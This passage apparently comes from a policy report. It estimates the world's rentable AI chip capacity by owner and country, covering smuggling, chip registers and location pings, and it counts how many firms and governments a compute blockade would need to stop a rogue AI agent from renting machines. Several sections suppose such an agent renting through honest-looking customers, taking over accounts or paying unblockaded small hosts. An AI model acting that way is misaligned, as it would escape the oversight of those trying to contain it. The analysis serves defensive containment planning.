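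The five largest sites are all in the United States and have about 4.9 million H100e in total. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million, more than all the American systems that Pilz and colleagues had found in early 2025 combined. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 100,000 H100e.

These sites aren't geographically representative. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and has found most of them in the United States, although it accepts smaller ones abroad to balance its coverage. It says that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, a 100-megawatt site would have about 118,000 H100e, so a site could be missing from the database and still be far too large to count as a small host. Most sites that opened before 2024 are also missing,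 and they probably hold many of the older A100s.

### Maps of cloud regions

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu checked which accelerators nine leading cloud providers, with about 70% of the global market, offered in each of their regions (clusters of large, interconnected data centres). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 regions, of which 132 had accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training AI models.

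The table compares the locations of those 132 regions with the nationalities of the firms that run them. The figures for firms come from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

| | Regions on its territory | Regions run by its firms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 (20%) | 87 (66%) |
| China | 22 (17%) | 39 (30%) |
| European Union (territory) or Europe (firms) | 27 (20%) | 6 (5%) |
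| Everywhere else | 57 (43%) | 0 |

At least 61 of the 87 American-run regions are outside the United States, and at least 17 of the 39 Chinese-run ones are outside China. The 57 regions in the bottom row are all run by companies under a foreign government's authority. In India, for example, the most recent list of companies with cloud regions, in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (August 2026), has four, all American: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In South Korea, by contrast, the domestic firms KT Cloud and NHN Cloud compete with the American ones.

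Each region counts once, whether it has a hundred accelerators or a hundred thousand. That is why the United States has only a fifth of the regions but about three-quarters of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. The regional count is better evidence of how many countries an agent could rent in than of how much it could rent in each. It also omits every provider outside the nine.

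The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has worked with Oxford researchers on a newer version of the map, described in its *AI compute*. Software queries each provider's systems for the chips on offer in each "availability zone", a subdivision of a region. This makes the map more detailed and easier to update, but it covers only seven providers and doesn't yet include Huawei, CoreWeave or Oracle. Each zone is graded by its best chip, so offering just one type of machine with A100s is enough for the top grade. The providers still don't disclose how many chips they have.

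Richardson and colleagues instead used monetary value as a rough measure of size. They found 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, that companies or governments had announced by the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects meant for AI, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, though this figure is probably too low because information on projects in China is scarce.

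The researchers couldn't identify an operator for another 36% of the value. If those projects have the same mix of operators as the rest, the American share of value is about 75%. However, the total includes projects that were still unbuilt. The study had no minimum project size, but the researchers searched public sources mainly for "sovereign" projects, so an ordinary small host would rarely have appeared.

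### Sovereign AI clouds

Governments that dislike relying on foreign clouds have been paying for their own. These sovereign projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's 2025 sales. If Nvidia's share of new chips matched its roughly 60% share of the existing stock, that would be about 9% of all the AI computing power sold that year.

The most detailed list of government-backed AI projects is *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. By June 2026 it included 185 projects, 59% of which involved infrastructure such as data centres. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

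The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, yet neither was among the main sources of Nvidia's sovereign sales in 2025. The most likely reason is that CNAS's totals include plans and signed contracts as well as money already spent. Much of the Emirati and Japanese total had probably not yet been spent on chips. Customers' addresses may also differ from where their chips end up.

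The projects below differ in how far along they are and in who controls them.

| Project | Status | Owner or sponsor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | Due in 2026 | G42 (builder) | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Running | Abu Dhabi's government | Oracle |
| Adastra2, France, 112 AMD chips | Running | GENCI, a national computing agency | CINES, a public computing centre |
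| 1HealthAI, Spain | In development | Spanish, Galician and EU bodies | CESGA, a public computing centre |
| SK Telecom's cluster, South Korea, up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s | Used to train a national model | SK Telecom | SK Telecom |
| African Compute Initiative, South Africa | In development | University of Cape Town | University of Cape Town |

Stargate UAE is by far the largest project in the table. G42, an AI firm controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building it, and Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* reports that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Its planned capacity is 1 gigawatt, part of a 5-gigawatt programme. If the first 200 megawatts all went to computers with Nvidia's GB200 chips, they could support about 240,000 H100e, nearly ten times the capacity of the chips Microsoft had licences for in 2025.

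None of that capacity was known to be running in late October 2026. The first phase was originally due to be completed in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). As of 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described it as expected in 2026.

War has also changed the plans for the rest of the campus. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. The Straits Times reports that the UAE will probably spread the remaining sites around the country and may put some underground.

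In the European Union, the public projects on CNAS's list are mostly for research. Scientists and companies apply for time on Adastra2 through a national allocation system, so an agent couldn't open an account with a credit card. The largest commercial sovereignty offerings come from American firms. Amazon, for example, plans to spend €7.8 billion on its European Sovereign Cloud, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that such products give customers more control over their data and machines, but often change how they depend on foreign companies without ending that dependence. That dependence would help a blockade because it leaves the American government with some authority over the providers.

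About half of the projects CNAS tracked disclose an American partner. That figure overstates American control of the machines, since many of these partners only supply chips or servers. Nvidia's chips, for example, are in 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026.

India, Saudi Arabia and several other countries have much larger plans. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more in six countries:

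| Country | Announced capacity, gigawatts |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 |
| India | 5 |
| South Korea | 4 |
| Canada | 3.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 |
| Brazil | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **23.6** |

This is one and a half times the 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. But these are announced plans, and Europe 2031 describes multi-gigawatt projects in these countries as riskier than those in the United States or Europe. It forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have only about 11% of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade.

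Access to electricity will strongly influence which planned data centres get built. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Companies should therefore be willing to pay at least twice the American price for electricity to open a year sooner. Carnegie ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive locations, so new capacity may stay concentrated in a few countries even as more governments announce plans.

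### How many governments have authority over most rentable capacity

None of these maps separates rentable chips from those their owners keep, so the shares below are original estimates for the end of 2025.

Corporate authority is the easiest to estimate because the earlier table of rentable capacity already groups it by owner. The hyperscalers rented out about 6.1 million H100e and CoreWeave rented out 0.85 million. All of these companies are American, and together they account for about 72% of the 9.6 million total, with a range of roughly 60% to 83% given the uncertainty in the earlier figures. The true American share is somewhat higher because it also includes Lambda, Crusoe and many small hosts.

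For territorial authority, the best starting point is Pilz and colleagues' finding that 75% of the performance in their dataset is in the United States. Some of that capacity isn't for rent. If all of Meta's and xAI's chips were in the United States, removing them would lower the American share to about 71%. The American share of rentable capacity could be lower still, because cloud providers also build data centres near their foreign customers. Richardson and colleagues cite a Synergy Research Group estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity, but that figure isn't specific to AI. The 77.6% in the newer version of Pilz and colleagues' dataset is a reasonable upper limit.

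The United States has supply authority over nearly all AI chips. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which draws on the Oxford research, says that over 95% of the world's accelerators use American companies' designs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Taiwan also has supply authority, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

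| Kind of authority | United States | China | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | about 70% (54–78%) | about 5–15% | about 10–40%, in at least 31 countries |
| Corporate | at least 72% (60–83%) | about 6% (3–10%) | at most about 21% in the central estimate |
| Supply | about 95% | up to about 5% | Taiwan, for most new chips |

*Original estimates of shares of rentable capacity. The supply row uses shares of all accelerators.*

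The United States alone could therefore reach more than half of rentable capacity, whichever kind of authority it used. Reaching 90% of the capacity outside China would be much harder. If the United States used corporate authority, it would need help from the governments of countries where some other neoclouds are based, such as the Netherlands for Nebius and the United Kingdom for Nscale. A handful of governments might be enough, but nobody knows the nationality of all the small hosts.

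A compute blockade that relied on territorial authority would probably need most of the European Union and another five to ten countries. That number is a guess, because no published map is precise enough to rank the smaller host countries by rentable capacity. Territorial authority would matter most for small hosting companies, which usually have all their machines in one country and aren't under the corporate authority of a cooperative foreign government.

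China needs separate treatment because it has authority over both the companies that own its clouds' chips and the territory where most of those chips are located. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China. The United States already refuses to sell China the most advanced chips and could refuse to sell it others, but refusing sales does not let it close an account at Alibaba Cloud.

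The different estimates of China's share mostly reflect different measures. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI computing at about 11% in gigawatts, twice the figure in H100e, because Chinese companies' chips do less arithmetic per watt. The H100e figure is closer to what a rogue agent could use, although it also leaves out smuggled chips.

Chinese clouds abroad are easier to deal with because the host government has territorial authority even if China refuses to help, but more governments would have to take part. Richardson and colleagues found eight countries in which Chinese firms were the only identified operators by investment value. Chinese operators were most common in parts of Africa and South Asia, such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh.

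If China stayed out and no host government stepped in, a blockade would lose about 6% of rentable capacity, or 0.6 million H100e. Governments that want to restrict AI development could face a similar problem. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that diplomatic or economic pressure might be enough to deal with a few uncooperative states, but that enough untracked chips in such states could defeat the restrictions even if most of the world's chips remained easy to track.

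## Chips that the estimates miss or misplace

Some chips could escape a blockade because its organisers don't know who has them. About a sixth of the world's AI computing power belongs to owners that the estimates above don't list separately, and smugglers have moved some of it into China. Other chips are sitting in warehouses or were never counted.

The table lists the main gaps at the end of 2025. The categories overlap, so their sizes can't be added together.

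| Gap | Rough size, H100e | Part of the 20 million total? |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Yes, under "everyone else" |
| Sold but not yet running | 4–8 million | Yes |
| Nvidia's unsold stock | perhaps 700,000 | No |
| Retired chips, some still in use elsewhere | No estimate, probably well under 2.5 million | Yes |
| Gaming cards | No estimate | No |
| Military sites | No estimate | Probably, under "everyone else" |
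| Owners not listed separately | about 3.3 million | Yes |

### Smuggled chips

The estimate of 660,000, an average of two calculations, comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers chips taken into China in breach of American export controls. If the estimate is right, smuggling supplied about a third of China's AI computing power.

One estimate starts from public allegations of smuggling, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that. In one, prosecutors say that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). The other case concerns chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm. Epoch AI discounts the total for allegations that may be false,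 then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggled chips, and that guess causes most of the uncertainty. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The result for both years is 700,000 H100e.

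An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk made a lower estimate of 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. These estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk's builds on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

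Trade records are a better check because they don't depend on anyone catching smugglers. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro servers' price per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. This covers only one route, so it is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand.

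Smuggling changes the earlier estimates of rentable capacity. Epoch AI assumes that the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI kept the chips they bought, so the smuggled chips must have come from "everyone else". If their new owners rent out half of them, as in the earlier table for other Chinese chips, China's share of rentable capacity rises from 6% to 9% and the small hosts' share falls from 13% to 9%. If 1.6 million H100e were smuggled, the shares would be 14% and 4%. Selling these chips is legal within China, so a Chinese host could presumably rent them out openly.

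### Idle, unsold and uncounted chips

Between 20% and 40% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 weren't yet running, on Epoch AI's assumptions about how long installation takes. CoreWeave seems to have installed its chips faster. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 781,000 H100e in operation out of 852,000, so 8% weren't yet running.

Politics can also keep chips idle. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Their combined computing power equals more than half of what Chinese companies had officially acquired by the end of 2025. Agents can't rent these chips while they are in storage, but Beijing could release them at any time.

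Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. Chip makers sold roughly 4 million H100e in the last quarter of that year. If Nvidia sold 60% of those, its inventory would be about 700,000 H100e. This estimate is very rough, because companies value inventory at cost and some of it is probably unfinished. Epoch AI knows of no large fleet that Nvidia runs for itself, so Nvidia probably rents out little of this stock before selling it.

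Retired chips cause the opposite problem, because the 20 million total includes every chip sold, even those since scrapped. A large cloud may also sell its old GPUs to a small host. The chips then move from a known provider to an unknown one, but the sales figures still show the original buyer. Nobody has estimated how often this happens. However, chip makers had sold only about 2.5 million H100e by early 2024, so old chips can't be a large part of today's computing power.

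The estimates leave out gaming cards because Epoch AI works out the number of chips from Nvidia's data-centre revenue. That was about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and sales of gaming cards fall in the other 12%. Some of these cards can run small models, and their owners can list them for rent on marketplaces.

Governments may have chips in military data centres that they won't let anyone track, and Barnett warns that some governments might stockpile more if they expected international restrictions on AI. These chips matter a great deal for a treaty that limits AI development but much less for a compute blockade, because armies don't normally rent out their computers.

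### Why the owner does not give the location

Epoch AI's ownership estimates don't cover where chips are located. Its separate database of data centres gives locations, but probably still covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. For the rest, the ownership estimates show how many chips Microsoft has, for example, but not how many are in Texas and how many in Abu Dhabi.

That matters little if Microsoft joins a blockade, but more if an owner refuses to help and a government has to use its territorial authority. The chips of owners who refuse are often the hardest to find.

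Import records can badly misstate where GPUs are. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. An estimate based on import records would have placed 50,000 GPUs, or about 111,000 H100e, in data centres where Nvidia couldn't find them. It is still unproven whether they went to China. The company's ownership is also hard to trace. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

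### The limit on confirmed coverage

Let *u* be the share of rentable capacity that nobody can attribute to a known provider. Confirmed coverage, the part of coverage that a blockade's organisers can vouch for, can't exceed 1 − *u*, whoever cooperates. If the providers that join hold a fraction *c* of the attributed capacity, then:

confirmed coverage = *c*(1 − *u*)

The true coverage is at least *c*(1 − *u*), and could be as high as *c*(1 − *u*) + *u* if all the unknown hosts turn the agent away or have no machines free.

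The earlier estimate of 13% (range 5% to 25%) for small hosts and everyone else is a reasonable starting point for *u*. It may be too high, because organisers could identify some of the medium-sized neoclouds it includes. Moving smuggled chips to the "China" category doesn't reduce *u*, because knowing which country the chips are in doesn't identify who hosts them.

Suppose that providers with 95% of the attributed capacity join:

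| *u* | Unattributed capacity, H100e | Highest possible confirmed coverage | Confirmed coverage if *c* = 95% | True coverage if *c* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 million | 95% | 90% | 90–95% |
| 13% | 1.2 million | 87% | 83% | 83–96% |
| 25% | 2.4 million | 75% | 71% | 71–96% |

*Original calculation, using 9.6 million rentable H100e.*

With *u* at 13%, organisers couldn't honestly claim 90% coverage even if every known provider joined, including the Chinese ones. They would have to identify more of the unknown providers to make that claim.

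Many errors in the ownership data don't affect these results. If Epoch AI has credited Amazon with 100,000 chips that belong to Google, coverage stays the same as long as both companies join the blockade and rent out similar shares of their chips. Installation delays also don't change coverage if they are equally long for everyone.

Coverage does change when a chip moves between a cooperating provider and an unknown host. If organisers had counted Megaspeed's missing chips as a cooperative firm's rentable capacity, but the chips were with an unknown host in China, coverage would be about 1.2 percentage points lower than the organisers thought. The double counting of Oracle's chips, mentioned earlier, had the opposite effect, because it made the unlisted owners look larger than they were and so would have made *u* too high.

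Uncounted chips reduce coverage by increasing the total. In the middle row of the table, adding 500,000 H100e of rentable gaming cards and other uncounted hardware would lower confirmed coverage from 83% to 79%.

### Registers and reporting duties

The most direct way to reduce *u* is to keep a register of who has each chip. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. They consider methods for monitoring consumer hardware, such as gaming cards, far less ready.

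The United States has no such register for exported chips. An expert quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after the chip changes hands. That body could be the Bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

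A register started now would miss most of the chips already sold, which are much harder to track than new ones. If the world's stock keeps tripling every year, these older chips will make up only a third of it after one year and a ninth after two, but there will still be millions of them.

Governments can also require or encourage people to report what they know. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, and Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling (NTD, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, 2026). Such measures could expose a large smuggling operation, because many people know about it, but they seem less likely to reveal a small host that has broken no law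 and has no reason to report itself.

### On-chip location checks

A chip can help prove its location by answering a signal, or "ping", from a server at a known place. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out that the chip was in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays.

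CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check and concluded that only pings and physical inspections were good enough. One of the researchers told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. But CSET says that pings have significant shortcomings. One is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key that proves its identity. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

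The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, with the final text due in December. The version a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The department could choose pings, inspections or another method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the deadlines are too long and that the inspections are only "periodic", so a smuggler with advance notice could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

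Industry groups object for other reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told a congressman who cosponsors the bill that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed the congressman's account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location features could give hackers a new way into the chips. Supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that impairs a chip.

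That limit may make the bill easier to pass, but it means the system would locate a chip without being able to stop it. The requirement also applies only to exported chips, so it would not identify small hosts in the United States. A ping shows roughly where a chip is, but not who rents it out or to whom. A register of operators would therefore help a blockade more than location checks alone, although pings could reveal errors in the register.

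## How many firms and governments would cover most capacity

Three or four firms rent out about half of the world's rentable AI chips, and about nine rent out 80%. A blockade would need roughly 55 firms to cover 95% and more than 200 to cover 99%, even if every firm always refused the agent. The United States alone has authority over more than half of the capacity, but a blockade probably couldn't reach 95% without China. These are estimates for the end of 2025, and they carry over the uncertainty in the earlier figures on ownership, rental and the number of providers.

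### The coverage formula

A provider's contribution to a blockade depends on its size and on how reliably it turns the agent away. Let *s* be a provider's share of rentable capacity and *e* the fraction of forbidden rentals that it really stops. Coverage is the sum of *s* × *e* over all providers:

coverage = *s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*e*ₙ

A firm with 20% of capacity that stops nine in ten forbidden rentals (*e* = 0.9) adds 18 percentage points to coverage. A firm that stays out has an *e* of zero and adds nothing. A firm that joins will usually have an *e* below 1, because an agent can rent through a customer who looks honest or take over someone else's account.

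Imperfect enforcement limits coverage no matter how many providers join. If every provider in the world joined and each stopped 95% of forbidden rentals, coverage would be 95%.

Nobody seems to have measured *e* for GPU rental. The counts of firms and governments below therefore use *e* = 1 for every provider that joins, so they are minimums.

### An illustration with ten large firms

The figures in this example are invented. Ten firms together have 85% of rentable capacity, and each stops 95% of forbidden rentals. Coverage is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%.

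The other 15% of capacity belongs to 300 hosts of equal size, so each has 0.05%. To raise the share of capacity inside the blockade from 85% to 95%, organisers would have to recruit 200 of them. If the ten large firms stopped every forbidden rental instead of 95% of them, effective coverage would rise by 4.25 percentage points, as much as if organisers recruited 85 small hosts that enforced the blockade perfectly.

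Real hosts aren't equal in size. Suppose instead that the second-largest host is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, roughly fits the sizes of many cities and companies. The largest of the 300 hosts would then have 2.4% of the world's rentable capacity and the smallest less than 0.01%.

| Share of capacity inside the blockade | Hosts needed if all are equal | Hosts needed under Zipf's law |
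|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 5 |
| 95% | 200 | 37 |
| 99% | 280 | 198 |

*Invented example. The ten large firms have already joined and have 85%.*

An uneven spread of capacity makes 95% coverage far easier to reach, because a few medium-sized hosts have most of the capacity still missing. It helps much less with 99% coverage, because the last few percent is scattered among very small hosts either way.

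### How many firms

The counts below rank providers by size, using the earlier estimate of 9.6 million rentable H100e and these assumptions:

- Microsoft, Amazon and Google each rent out more than Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, which suggests that it owned about 1 million by the end of the year.
- CoreWeave comes next, with 0.85 million H100e.
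- The remaining capacity belongs to 15 more neoclouds, ten Chinese clouds and 300 small hosts. Sizes within each of these groups follow Zipf's law. That gives the largest Chinese cloud about a third of the group's capacity, close to Alibaba's share of AI cloud revenue in China.
- A marketplace such as Vast.ai counts as one firm, because one decision covers all its machines.

The central count for available capacity uses the midpoints of the earlier estimates of free chips. The ranges in brackets combine the low and high estimates in the ways that would make a blockade easiest and hardest.

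| Share of capacity | Firms needed, rentable capacity | Firms needed, available capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 (3–4) | 9 (4–15) |
| 80% | 9 (6–17) | 50 (12–90) |
| 95% | 55 (27–110) | 190 (45–235) |
| 99% | 215 (125–260) | 295 (195–305) |

*Original calculation for the end of 2025, assuming perfect enforcement.*

SemiAnalysis's ratings offer a rough check on the table. SemiAnalysis believed that the 26 providers in its first edition had 90% of the rental market, and Nanos and colleagues put the share of the 84 in the second at 95%. Those weren't necessarily the largest providers, so by these figures it would take at most 26 firms to cover 90% and at most 84 to cover 95%. The method used for the table gives 27 and about 55, which agrees well with those limits. If the small hosts were all the same size, 95% would take more than 210 firms, which is hard to reconcile with the limit of 84.

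This check is less reliable because it isn't clear how fully SemiAnalysis counted Chinese clouds. If it left them out entirely, its 84 firms would have had only about 89% of the world's rentable capacity.

The count for 99% also depends heavily on how many small hosts exist. viabandwidth (2026) lists 588 operators and has verified that 157 of them run their own equipment. The directory is error-prone, as its entry for SemiAnalysis shows, but the assumed 300 small hosts could easily be too few. If 560 small hosts shared the same capacity, the count for 95% would rise only from 55 to about 70, but the count for 99% would rise from 215 to more than 350.

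Small hosts have a far larger share in the available column, which matters when an agent is looking for a new machine. At the pessimistic end of the range, they have 85% of the free chips, and even the top 15 firms in that ranking have only half.

The available column can also change within weeks. In September 2026, Nanos and colleagues wrote that GPU supply had "gone to zero". In such a market, a large share of the free machines could belong to whichever hosts lost a customer that day, so a ranking made in advance would be of little use. The rentable column is steadier. SpaceX's move into renting in 2026 added one name near the top but barely changed the totals.

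### How many governments

A government has corporate authority over firms headquartered in its country. The American hyperscalers and CoreWeave have 72% of rentable capacity. If half of the capacity of other non-Chinese providers also belongs to American firms, the United States has corporate authority over about 83% of the total, China over 6% and all other countries over 11%.

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer covers far more of the capacity under each government's territorial authority than the maps of large sites do. It estimates national shares from customs records, which is possible because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports. Epoch AI found that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Those shares are close to the 75%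 and 15% that Pilz and colleagues found in their much smaller sample.

The customs figures include chips that aren't for rent. If all of Meta's and xAI's chips are in the United States, removing them leaves 67% of the remaining chips in the United States, 12% in China and 21% in other countries. Customs records also don't always show where smugglers take chips after import, so China's true share may be higher.

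Capacity outside the United States and China is harder to divide by country. viabandwidth lists operators in 48 countries, so the table divides this capacity among the other 46, on the assumption that their shares again follow Zipf's law.

| Share of rentable capacity | Governments needed, corporate authority | Governments needed, territorial authority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 (1–3) | 3 (2–5) |
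| 95% | 8 (7–18) | 18 (9–25) |
| 99% | 33 (31–40) | 40 (34–42) |

*Original calculation, assuming that China takes part wherever its share would reduce the count.*

China's participation changes these results more than any other country's. Without China, all other governments together could cover at most about 94% of capacity through corporate authority (range 90–97%) and about 88% through territorial authority. The United States could still reach 80% through corporate authority, probably by itself. To reach 80% through territorial authority, it would need about eight other governments, rather than just China and one more.

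China matters even more if an agent needs a certain number of chips and their speed is less important. According to 蕃新聞, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

The United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, more than its 72% share since 2022, so territorial authority was becoming more concentrated. But several other countries plan very large projects, which could make it less concentrated. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists up to 600,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Humain in Saudi Arabia, 260,000 Blackwell chips for South Korea's national programme and 100,000 GPUs for Stargate Norway. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, these would total up to 2.4 million H100e, more than twice what Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

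Most of this planned capacity may arrive late or never. Air Street Press's tracking of all Nvidia systems of this generation shows that under 5% of the chips were running by July 2026 and about 80% had only been announced. If the projects go ahead, they would put more capacity under the territorial authority of governments outside the United States.

The counts also treat each government as a single decision-maker with the power to act. The European Union could reduce the number of governments needed by acting for its members together. A government without a suitable law would add no capacity to the blockade's coverage until it passed one.

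### What the sum leaves out

The chance that the agent fails to find a machine can be far lower than coverage, which was 81% in the illustration above. If the agent tried each of the ten large firms once, and each independently had a 95% chance of stopping it, the chance that all ten stopped it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even then, the agent could try the 300 hosts outside the blockade, and it would almost certainly find a machine unless all of them were full.

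Hosts outside the blockade can also free up machines that are already rented. When a startup's contract ends, a small host could rent the machine to an agent that pays a little more, and the startup could move to a large cloud that belongs to the blockade. Over several months, the limit on what the agent can rent is therefore closer to these hosts' total capacity than to the part that is free today. At the end of 2025, small hosts had about 1.2 million H100e in total, of which somewhere between 17,000 and 170,000 were free.

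This kind of swap is slower for providers with long contracts. It's easier when other providers have spare capacity, because the displaced customer can rent from them.

The formula also adds up providers as if each acted alone, but one firm's refusal often works only if another firm's does too. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* gives the example of a site in Ward County, Texas, which Ionic Digital owns and the neocloud Nscale leases for ten and a half years. Nscale planned to install about 104,000 GB300 chips there, or roughly 260,000 H100e, to supply Microsoft from the third quarter of 2026.

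If Microsoft rents those chips to its own customers, its refusal would matter more than Nscale's, as with the CoreWeave chips that it resells. The 260,000 H100e should then count as Microsoft's in the formula. That would make a blockade easier to organise, because the capacity would move from a mid-sized firm to one that any serious blockade would include anyway. It would also make Microsoft's *e* more important, since a gap in its checks would expose Nscale's chips as well.

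Firms' decisions may also depend on what their competitors do. In the illustration, suppose that each of the ten large firms has a 90% chance of agreeing to join. If they decide separately and the blockade goes ahead with whoever agrees, it will include 76.5% of capacity on average. If every firm insists that all the others join too, the chance that the blockade goes ahead is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the average falls to 30%. Organisers would therefore cover much more capacity on average with a scheme that can start with seven or eight firms than with one that needs all ten. A legal duty on all ten to join would remove the problem, at least within one country.

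Finally, refusing to serve an agent costs a firm more as other firms also refuse. While many hosts are willing, competition keeps the agent's price roughly at the market rate. The last willing host has no competitors, so if an eight-GPU machine normally rents for $20,600 a month and the agent can earn $60,000 a month with it, that host could charge almost $60,000 and make almost $39,400 extra each month.

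If the authorities catch one such rental in ten, a fine would need to be about $394,000 for each month of the rental to outweigh that gain.

The last host still selling probably can't charge much more until a blockade is nearly complete, because two willing hosts with idle machines are enough to bid the price back down, and a host may not know that it is the last one. But the final few hosts have the most to gain from staying out of the blockade, and they are also the hardest to find.

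### Whether coverage is eroding

The largest firms' share of rentable GPU capacity has risen, which suggests that a blockade has become easier. But there are also more providers, and more capacity outside the largest firms, which suggests that it has become harder.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' share of installed capacity | 63%, early 2024 | 71%, end of 2025 | How many firms must agree to deny very large amounts of computing power |
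| Providers on SemiAnalysis's list | 124, October 2024 | 323, September 2026 | How many firms organisers must find and persuade |
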